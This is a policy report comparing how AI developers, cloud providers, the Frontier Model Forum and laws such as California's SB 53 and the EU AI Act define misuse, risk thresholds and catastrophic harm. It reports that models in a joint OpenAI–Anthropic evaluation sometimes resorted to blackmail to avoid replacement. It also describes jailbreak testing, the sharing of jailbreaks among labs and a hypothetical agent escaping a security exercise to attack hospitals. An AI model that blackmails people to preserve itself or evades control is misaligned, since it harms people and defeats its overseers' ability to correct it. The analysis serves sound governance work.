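A customer who rents Claude or Grok through a cloud provider is generally bound by two definitions of misuse, the developer's and the provider's. On Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts models, automated checks may look for breaches of either company's rules, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Microsoft clarified in June 2026 that its code of conduct also applies to models on Azure that it neither makes nor sells itself, according to its *Summary of Changes*. xAI's policy also covers the use of Grok on Azure, and Microsoft gives xAI the right to enforce it. Where the two companies' rules differ, the customer must in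 effect follow the stricter rule.

Who can review customers' traffic on Amazon Bedrock depends on the model and has changed over time. When Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to agree that Anthropic could receive their prompts and the model's outputs, keep them for 30 days and have people review them. For earlier models, the data had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now keeps Fable traffic for up to 30 days and may review it, but does not pass it to Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only traffic that a classifier flags, and checks it automatically.

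On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, customers with Anthropic's vetted access must switch on data sharing with Anthropic, which lets Anthropic look for misuse itself. On Amazon Bedrock, it relies on AWS to recognise misuse as Anthropic defines it. Anthropic hasn't fully accepted this reliance on AWS for vetted users. It says Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review its programme requires, and on that platform it admits only organisations with an exemption from data retention. Its statement about human review seems to conflict with AWS's documents, which describe human review by AWS.

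Anthropic is also introducing a system in which large customers store the data on cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects their privacy and may well catch a rogue employee, but it would be a weak check if the organisation's managers were misusing the model. Much therefore depends on how carefully Anthropic chooses the customers.

Cloud providers and developers can both cut off a customer. AWS may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if a customer breaks the rules or ignores its questions. Microsoft may withdraw a service at its sole discretion. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows it to slow, suspend or end access to its products. A developer can also withdraw a model from everyone at once. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June 2026, and customers of all three clouds lost access without having broken any rule.

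### A hazard list written by companies and academics

MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, has a list that belongs to no single provider. A working group of researchers and engineers from universities and companies maintains its safety benchmark, AILuminate. Version 1.0 divides harmful answers into twelve categories:

- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
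- indiscriminate weapons, which include CBRN weapons
- suicide and self-harm
- hate, defamation, violations of privacy and violations of intellectual property
- sexual content
- specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, that a model gives without proper caution

MLCommons uses AILuminate as the baseline for a jailbreak test. Testers first measure how safely a model answers ordinary prompts, then attack it with standard tricks such as role play. The same automated evaluator judges both sets of answers. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of 39 text models received a lower safety grade under attack, and that the average score fell by about 20 percentage points. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government agency IMDA are partners in the project and are developing a Chinese-language version. MLCommons also offers the jailbreak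 test to organisations that need evidence for audits of how they manage AI.

Two testers who use the same prompts and the same evaluator should get similar results, which none of the usage policies can offer. But the list has no separate category for cyberattacks. Its grades also don't depend on who asked, so they can't distinguish a company that gives exploits only to accredited testers from one that gives them to anyone.

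### Why dual use resists a fixed line

The definitions agree most on requests that are almost never legitimate, whatever the context. Anthropic, OpenAI, AWS and Microsoft all forbid customers from spreading ransomware or taking a stranger's network offline. But as the hospital example shows, their definitions differ as soon as the owner has given permission.

A provider could define misuse by technique, as Anthropic largely did in July. A classifier can apply such a rule to text alone, but the rule blocks defenders who need the same technique. A definition based on what other models can already do blocks fewer defenders, but it changes whenever those models improve. A definition based on authorisation follows the distinction that security professionals make, but the provider must check documents and identities, and a user with genuine permission can still exceed it.

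Authorisation is probably the best basis for a common definition, because it doesn't change with each new model and two companies could examine the same evidence. OpenAI already requires explicit permission from the system's owner, and Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But the companies have no way to accept each other's checks, so a testing firm has to apply to each developer separately. Anthropic's approval doesn't even carry over to the same firm's other Anthropic accounts.

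## Joint safety work among frontier developers

Six of the companies that would have to accept each other's ratings already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023 and called on other developers to join, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined on May 20, 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. In January 2026 the members were still the same six and did not include xAI, which has its own safety framework.

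The Forum is a non-profit with the legal form that US trade associations usually take. Its member companies fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees its director, Chris Meserole, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. To join, a company needs evidence that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, published guidelines for assessing their risks, and a review process that can delay or suspend a release, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must also support outside safety research and pay towards the Forum's work for at least three years. Critics object to such a closed membership, though rivals in a small group probably talk more freely about weaknesses.

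For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. All six companies accept this definition, and an outsider could roughly check whether a model meets it by using published test scores. But the definition only helps to decide who may join, and a model can meet it without being dangerous.

### Which risks qualify

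In June 2025 the Forum described what its members' safety frameworks had in common. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features of the risks that such frameworks suit best:

- The model adds to the risk. It isn't just another tool that works about as well as a search engine.
- The harm could be severe and widespread.
- There is a credible path to that harm, even if the event is unlikely.
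- The harm could arrive too suddenly to stop, or be impossible to reverse.

Two companies could apply this list to the same risk and disagree. Meta's framework, for example, includes widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. A model that ran convincing scams in bulk might well have the first three features, but the fourth is doubtful because losses from scams build up over time and banks and police can respond.

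The Forum also acknowledges that developers have no standard figure for "severe". It suggests economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, whereas OpenAI's framework refers to hundreds of billions. A cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $50 billion would count as severe by the Forum's figure but not by OpenAI's.

The Forum found consensus emerging on three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last covers AI systems that act against human intentions and those that improve themselves quickly, for instance by automating AI research. This domain has no historical precedent or established method of assessment.

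The consensus is looser than it sounds, because each member's framework covered at least two of the three domains, but not necessarily all three. Members also differed on how to judge the likelihood of a threat and how to reduce it. Their agreement on which subjects to worry about is useful, but it does not define levels of severity.

### Two thresholds in sequence

Earlier that year, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) had described a threshold as a sign that a model needs closer inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards. The June report distinguishes two thresholds. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards. Once a model crosses it, the company uses an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether the model, with its safeguards,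 is safe enough to release or train further.

The model in the earlier example, which finds unknown flaws in well-defended systems and writes attacks on them, crosses the first threshold even if nobody outside the company can use it. If its developer then adds filters and vets the users until testers can no longer get working attacks out of it, it may pass the second threshold. If the developer instead published the model's weights, it would probably fail, because anyone could run it without the filters.

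This distinction explains how OpenAI could rate a model Critical and Meta could rate the same model only Moderate, with both ratings correct. OpenAI's High and Critical tiers describe what a model can do, so they belong to the first threshold. Meta's tiers described the risk in the planned deployment, so the Forum places them at the second.

The Forum produced a shared definition of two thresholds, so a reader can now ask any member which one a rating refers to. It did not set the cut-off for either, and each company decides for itself how much risk reduction the second threshold requires. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms.

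### A fixed baseline or marginal risk

The June report leaves open one disagreement, about what a company should compare its model with when it assesses risk. The company can use the world at a fixed date, such as 2023, or it can measure marginal risk by comparing the model with everything available at release, including competitors' models.

In an invented example, there are 100 serious cyberattacks in 2023. Three developers then release one model each, under the same rule that each model may add no more than five attacks a year.

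| Release | Attacks per year afterwards | Increase over the previous total | Increase since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 104 | 4 | 4 |
| Second model | 108 | 4 | 8 |
| Third model | 112 | 4 | 12 |

If the developers measure marginal risk, all three models pass because each adds four attacks a year, but only the first passes if they compare with 2023. Every developer has followed the marginal rule, yet together the models add 12 attacks a year, over twice the increase allowed for any one model. Ten more such releases would bring the total to 152 attacks a year. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

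A fixed baseline catches the problem but has two drawbacks. If the second developer holds its model back and a competitor releases an equally capable one with weaker safeguards, attacks rise anyway and the careful company loses customers. Attacks can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. If criminals got better ordinary tools and attacks rose to 106, even a model that added none would fail a simple comparison with 2023. The Forum raises both objections and doubts that developers could keep to a fixed baseline without industry-wide or international standards.

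In June 2025 its members had not settled on one approach:

- Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before safeguards. It could reconsider the safeguards it required if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones.
- OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It first had to confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it had to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.
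- Google warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them too.
- Microsoft, Amazon and Meta compared a model with what was already available. For Meta that explicitly included other frontier models.

Anthropic's combination is reasonable. A fixed date keeps its ability ratings comparable from one model to the next, and the exception for safeguards makes sense because one company's restraint can't undo a competitor's release. But the exception also means the safeguards may weaken over time, even if the ratings don't.

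The Forum suggests that each developer could promise to be at least as strict as current practice in the field, and share enough about its safeguards for others to match them. This would discourage companies from undercutting each other, but it would not prevent risk creep, because all the developers in the example could be equally strict while each release still added four attacks.

### What the biological and cyber thresholds settled

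The Frontier Model Forum came closest to a shared severity threshold in biology. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) found slight variations on one threshold in all six members' frameworks. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Crossing it is a reason for further assessment or safeguards, but doesn't prove that a novice could carry out an attack, because the novice would still need materials and a laboratory.

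This settled whose abilities matter most and what kind of help counts, but it left "significant" undefined. The Forum warned that the ambiguity could make it hard to compare companies, and nine months later it repeated the warning almost word for word in its report on cyber risks.

The baseline also remained open. OpenAI compared a model with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available. A new model that helps novices a great deal, but no more than free chatbots already do, could cross OpenAI's threshold and not Amazon's, although both companies accept the Forum's wording.

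Two companies may agree that a model has crossed a risk threshold but label it differently. Microsoft rated a model Critical if it made it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon. OpenAI rated that kind of help only High. A cloud customer who saw "Critical" from one company and "High" from the other might wrongly conclude that the first model was more dangerous.

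The members also agreed on some principles of testing, including that a company should base its decision on several kinds of evidence, such as benchmarks, expert attacks on the model and trials that compare people with and without AI help. The Forum said it was unclear which combination was enough. It has helped pay for better tests through the AI Safety Fund, which has allocated more than $10 million to research, including a test of models' abilities in virology, according to the Forum's *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*. Companies that use the same test can compare scores, even if they disagree about which score is dangerous.

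The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes two thresholds on which members were converging: significant help that lets people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the ability to carry out a whole attack without human involvement. Nearly every member also treated the discovery of zero-days as a major step. Several thresholds depend on how well defended the target is, but the Forum found little agreement on what counts as good security. A tester at one company might call a fully updated office network "hardened", while a tester at another might expect far more.

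Two further gaps matter for any future scale. Most frameworks don't cover how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use a model, although such groups may be able to do the most harm. The Forum also left open how to count help spread across many people. If a model made 10,000 amateurs slightly more effective, their combined attacks might overwhelm defenders, but a threshold based on what one attacker can do would not reflect the change.

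The companies also use different tests. The Forum listed nine public benchmarks that its members had cited in their own documents. No benchmark was cited by more than three of the six companies, and seven were cited by only one. The list was incomplete, so the overlap may be greater. Even when companies use the same test, their results may not be comparable. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of data. The tester chooses which hacking tools to give it, and there is no standard set, so the same model may score higher at a company that gives it better tools.

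The agreement may not last, either. The cyber report includes a threshold from Anthropic's scaling policy as of January 2026, but the current version of the policy has no such threshold. The Forum can record what its members' policies have in common, but any member can change its own policy.

### What the companies disclose, and to whom

To compare two companies' ratings, an outsider needs to know how each company reached them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, divides the results of biological safety tests into three tiers:

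- Public: the research question, the general method, the kinds of people who took part, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers: full threat models, detailed methods and the interpretation of the results.
- Private: specific ways to exploit a model, the training data and private datasets. Only those who need the information to reduce the risk should receive it.

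These tiers grade how sensitive information is, not how dangerous a model is. They are still a shared definition, and a sensible one, because a detailed safety report could help an attacker. But they make it harder to check whether companies' ratings match. The public may learn that a model is "high" risk, while the threat model that explains the rating is shared only within the trusted network.

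The Forum says that a company whose model has crossed a threshold may keep most potentially harmful details private and publish little more than the overall risk level. Some experts it consulted wanted more openness when a company says its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders might therefore see less evidence for high risk ratings than for low ones.

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing three categories of information with one another, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The first is flaws in models, including jailbreaks and the deliberate corruption of training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum treats this exchange as separate from incident reporting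 and explains the distinction in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks members exchanged or how quickly anyone acted on them. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but a yearly count would reveal very little.

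At that point, sharing with companies outside the Forum was only a planned pilot. The Forum's director still described the channel as private in June 2026, in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026).

Members mostly exchange data. A company that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own model without agreeing with the sender about how severe it is. That makes sharing easier, but it doesn't help a busy security team decide which warning to read first. The Forum has separately proposed a way to rate jailbreaks.

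Members have also used the exchange to write guidance on how models should answer dual-use questions about biology and cybersecurity, and to build datasets for testing those answers. In February 2026 the Forum said it hoped to tell the public more later that year. If several companies trained their filters on the same guidance, they would be much closer to a common definition of misuse than their published policies suggest.

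### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the tests, so the results reflect the models more than the products that customers used.

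Anthropic mostly placed the models in simulated situations to see whether they flattered users, helped with misuse or acted against their operators to avoid replacement. It found o3 at least as well behaved overall as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Models from both companies sometimes resorted to blackmail when the scenario gave them a strong reason and an easy opportunity.

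OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

The last result shows why data alone doesn't create a common scale, since the companies could agree on every number and still rank the models differently. One rater could call the Claude models safer because they made fewer false statements, while another could mark them down because a model that declines most questions is not much use.

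The exercise was also valuable because a competitor, unlike a model's developer, has no interest in a good result. A competitor may want a bad result, but Anthropic's praise for o3 suggests that this interest didn't dominate. The two companies did not adopt common severity levels, and each relied on its own tests. If both had applied the same tests to the same models, they could have measured how often their ratings agreed, as researchers have done for CVSS. The companies called the exercise a pilot, and it is unclear whether they have repeated it with later models.

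### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is a joint defensive project that Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities it considered too dangerous for general release. The partners, which included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, were to use the model to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

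*Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) connects the launch with a warning from Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's frontier red team, that models can now hack devices and steal money. Graham also wants safety standards for the whole industry, but Glasswing doesn't supply them. Its partners share a model and what they learn from using it. They can rate each flaw they find with CVSS, but the score describes the flawed software, so nobody can use it to tell whether Mythos Preview is more dangerous than a competitor's model.

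The industry's defensive work is also divided. In July 2026 Nvidia led the formation of another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, after a security breach by an OpenAI agent. More than 30 companies joined, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). Both groups may well make software safer, but a second alliance adds another set of companies that would have to agree on a common scale.

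### A planned standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning an organisation with a more direct role in setting standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create a body, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. In September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with the other two companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

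The companies at first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order lost momentum because it lacked support within the administration. They then decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the body would write rules for pre-release tests and incident reports and decide how outside auditors qualify. The companies had not explained how it would enforce its rules.

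Such a body could set cut-offs, which the Forum has not done. An auditor can't check whether a model provides "significant" help without knowing how much help counts as significant, which baseline to use and which tests to run. The three companies have been discussing those questions in the Forum since at least 2025 without settling them.

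## Catastrophic harm as defined in law

Legislators in California and New York have set a number for how much harm counts as catastrophic, which the Forum's members left vague. The European Union regulates the same companies without such a number. All three leave the developer to work out which of a model's abilities could lead to that harm.

### The definitions

California's law dates from September 2025. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually shortened to SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to great harm in a single incident. The incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property losses and damage above $1 billion. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident:

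- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an incident that kills 30 people and seriously injures 25 meets the threshold. Two separate incidents that kill 30 people each do not meet it, because casualties are not added across incidents.

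The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It also excludes information that the public can find elsewhere in much the same form, unless the other source is itself a general-purpose AI model. This settles part of the dispute over baselines, because a developer can cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that its model's answer added no risk.

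New York's definition changed after the state first enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. Articles from that month, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), give the outdated definition of "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version defines catastrophic risk the same way as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

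An earlier draft of California's law also had a higher threshold, of more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature later halved it to 50, and the enacted text does not explain why.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets out which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a risk specific to those models' high-impact abilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The Act sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses.

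Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which is more specific than the Act itself. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, considering examples that range from major accidents to damage to privacy and democratic processes.

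The laws also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact abilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, while SB 53 applies only above 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's rules but not California's, however dangerous it turned out to be. The experts who led drafting of the EU chapter expected it to bind about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU's threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

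The British government's National Risk Register is a public guide to the emergencies the country could face. Its top level of impact, "catastrophic", means more than 1,000 deaths or costs in the tens of billions of pounds. The register is for planning and puts no duties on AI developers.

| | EU AI Act and its code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, final version | UK National Risk Register |
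|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident | Same as California | More than 1,000 |
| Money | No figure | More than $1 billion in lost or damaged property in one incident | Same as California | Tens of billions of pounds |
| Causes covered | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and any other systemic risk the developer identifies | Expert-level CBRN help; cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Same as California | Any national emergency, including natural disasters |
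| Exclusions | Risks that are not specific to high-impact abilities | Information available from sources other than AI models; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Falls in share value don't count as lost property | Same three exclusions from the definition | None specific to AI |

The American threshold for deaths is a twentieth of the British one and also includes serious injuries. It is far below the thousands of deaths or grave injuries that OpenAI counts as severe.

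### A cyberattack that kills 60 people

Suppose that in February 2027 an AI agent built on a frontier model breaks out of a security exercise and, with nobody directing it, attacks the network of a hospital group with sites in California, New York and Germany. Sixty patients die, and the attack destroys $2 billion worth of equipment and data. The model's developer is large enough to be covered by all three laws and has signed the EU code.

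In California, the event crosses both cut-offs, and a cyberattack without human oversight is one of the listed causes. The developer's lawyers might argue that nobody could have foreseen it, since the definition covers only foreseeable risks. That argument would probably not help much, because SB 53 separately treats any loss of control that causes death or injury as a critical safety incident. The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services and take the steps it committed to in its own framework.

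SB 53 does not require the developer to withdraw the model, and it sets no penalty for the deaths themselves. The state's Attorney General can sue if the developer fails to report the incident, makes a materially false statement about the risk, or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of the damage in this example. The victims' families might still win compensation under other laws.

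New York would classify the event the same way, and the developer would report it to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

In the EU, whether a risk is systemic does not depend on the number of deaths. The code lists cyber offence and loss of control as systemic risks, so the developer should have assessed them before it released the model. After the attack, it must report the incident, as it would have to even if only one person had died. If the attack has undermined its argument that the model's risks are acceptable, it must also revise that argument and send the revision to the EU's AI Office. If the risks are no longer acceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks before it continues, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

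The same attack is not catastrophic by the British register's figures. It killed well under 100 people, compared with the register's figure of 1,000, and $2 billion is roughly £1.5 billion.

In California, whether people directed the attack would matter more than a large change in the death toll. If a criminal gang had chosen the hospitals and approved each step, the same people would have died, but the model would have acted under human supervision, obeyed its users and helped nobody with a CBRN weapon. The attack would probably fall outside the definition in both California and New York. A state lawyer could argue that a jailbroken model has evaded its developer's control, though that phrase fits a model acting on its own much better. The EU code does not have this gap, because its description of cyber offence includes making attacks easier for malicious people.

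This is odd, because most companies' cyber thresholds mainly address attackers who use a model as a tool. A company that tested only for catastrophic risk as the two states define it could neglect the kind of misuse it is most likely to see.

### What companies still decide for themselves

Under SB 53, a large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased models from theft. The developer chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards, and no California official has to approve any of them before a release.

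Two companies could test their models on the same 100 practice cyberattacks but set different limits. Suppose one promises to hold back any model that completes 30 or more, the other sets its limit at 90, and each releases a model that completes 50. The first company has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million, while the second has complied, although its model is just as capable.

SB 53 therefore penalizes a company for breaking its commitments but not for making weak ones, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to commit to less. The first company could have raised its limit to 60 before the release, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. The penalty may also be one reason Anthropic keeps its California compliance framework separate from its better-known scaling policy.

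Companies still may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and journalists, customers and competitors can read what they publish. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. They must also explain how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the industry ever agreed on common severity levels, a company that ignored them would have to account for that publicly.

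New York requires the same frameworks but gives its regulator more discretion. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, developers' fees will fund the new office, which can issue rules as well as enforce the law. The office might issue rules that require more precise thresholds, but the law is not yet in effect, so nobody knows how strict they will be.

The EU code sets stricter conditions on the framework itself. For each of the four listed risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's present abilities. The signatory must also outline the safeguards each tier would require, estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests.

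Signatories still decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that they must decide in advance, so that they can't relax their standards as a release approaches. This protection is partial, because a company may update its framework if it records how and why. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also lets signatories express their risk estimates as a word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood and impact, or a range of probabilities and losses in euros. If one company reported a "moderate" cyber risk and another a 1–2% chance of €5 billion in damage, the AI Office could not tell from those ratings alone which was worse.

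The Commission can reject a company's conclusion, however. The AI Office receives the framework without redactions, and following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act. The Commission may request safeguards under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act if its own evaluation of a model raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The obligations began in August 2025, but enforcement started only on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

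Laws that rely on company frameworks are becoming more common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on such laws and lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Illinois has since enacted one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, defends the approach by arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, since companies themselves have had to replace tests within months. But relying on company frameworks also brings the companies' disagreements into the law.

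### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should carry out SB 53 a year after it passed. The report describes the law as a response to a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, society stays exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that legislators lack by having companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasons for them, and having public bodies check what the companies say.

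The need for evidence has grown since the law passed. Singer and colleagues note that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that used to be hypothetical. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

The law has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, but its own system of oversight is unfinished. Singer and colleagues are still advising California on basic choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports. They conclude that the state needs to strengthen model evaluation, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The public can't yet judge the incident reports, because the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027.

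Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies follow their frameworks, and that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute largely supports this criticism. It gives no official the power to inspect a company or test its models, although it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally and protects employees who report serious dangers. The earlier draft that the Assembly committee analysed would have required outside audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not.

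Carnegie's more favourable account comes from people who know the law well, but not all of them are independent of it. One contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has moved to Anthropic. Even so, their recommendations point to much the same weakness that the critics identify.

California may soon go further. In November 2026 it unveiled proposals that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Monitors could check whether a company had applied its own thresholds honestly, but they would still be checking each company against a different set of thresholds.

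The figure of 50 people may last longer than the rest. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains that figure.

### Whether a death count can guide a release

A numerical threshold leaves less room for disagreement than a word like "significant", which two careful officials could interpret differently. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which gathered experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss common risk tiers, reported the argument that numerical tiers clarify how a dangerous capability relates to the harm it is likely to cause. Nuclear safety and aviation already work this way. Where numbers aren't feasible, the group recommended systematic modelling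 in words.

The main objection to using a death count is that a company has to decide whether to release a model before anybody has died. SB 53 partly answers this by defining a risk, so developers are supposed to think ahead to incidents that could kill more than 50 people. But the law gives no figure for how likely such an incident must be for the risk to count as "material". One company might apply the word to a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year and another might ignore anything below 1 in 20, and both could defend their reading.

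A fixed cut-off can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one model will almost certainly contribute each year to an accident that kills 40 people, while another has a 1 in 100 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 60. The expected toll is about 40 deaths a year for the first model and 0.6 for the second, but only the second can pose a catastrophic risk under California's definition. The same problem arises with harm that builds up slowly, such as a thousand separate accidents with one death each.

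Even after an event, the count may require judgment. In the hospital example, some of the 60 patients who died might have died anyway, so investigators would have to decide how many of the deaths the attack caused. If they settled on 48, whether the attack met the legal definition would depend on how many other people were seriously injured and how much property was lost.

These are good reasons not to use a death count alone, but a developer can use one to set its capability thresholds. It can start from an incident with more than 50 deaths, work out which attacks could cause one, identify what attackers can't yet do without help, and test before release whether the model provides that help. The EU code requires measurable capability tiers but doesn't specify how much harm they should prevent. SB 53 does specify the harm, but it doesn't require the tiers to be measurable, so a developer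 that follows both has to connect the two itself. Two companies could start from the same 50 deaths and set different thresholds, for example because one assumes the attacker is a lone amateur and the other assumes a trained team.

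## Grading AI incidents after they happen

After an incident, raters have to decide what happened, whether AI helped to cause it and how bad it was, rather than predict what a model might do. Much of the evidence is often still missing when they do this.

### From hazard to disaster

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses four terms to grade AI events. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. An AI incident is one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. A serious incident involves grave harm, such as a death, and a disaster disrupts a whole community or society.

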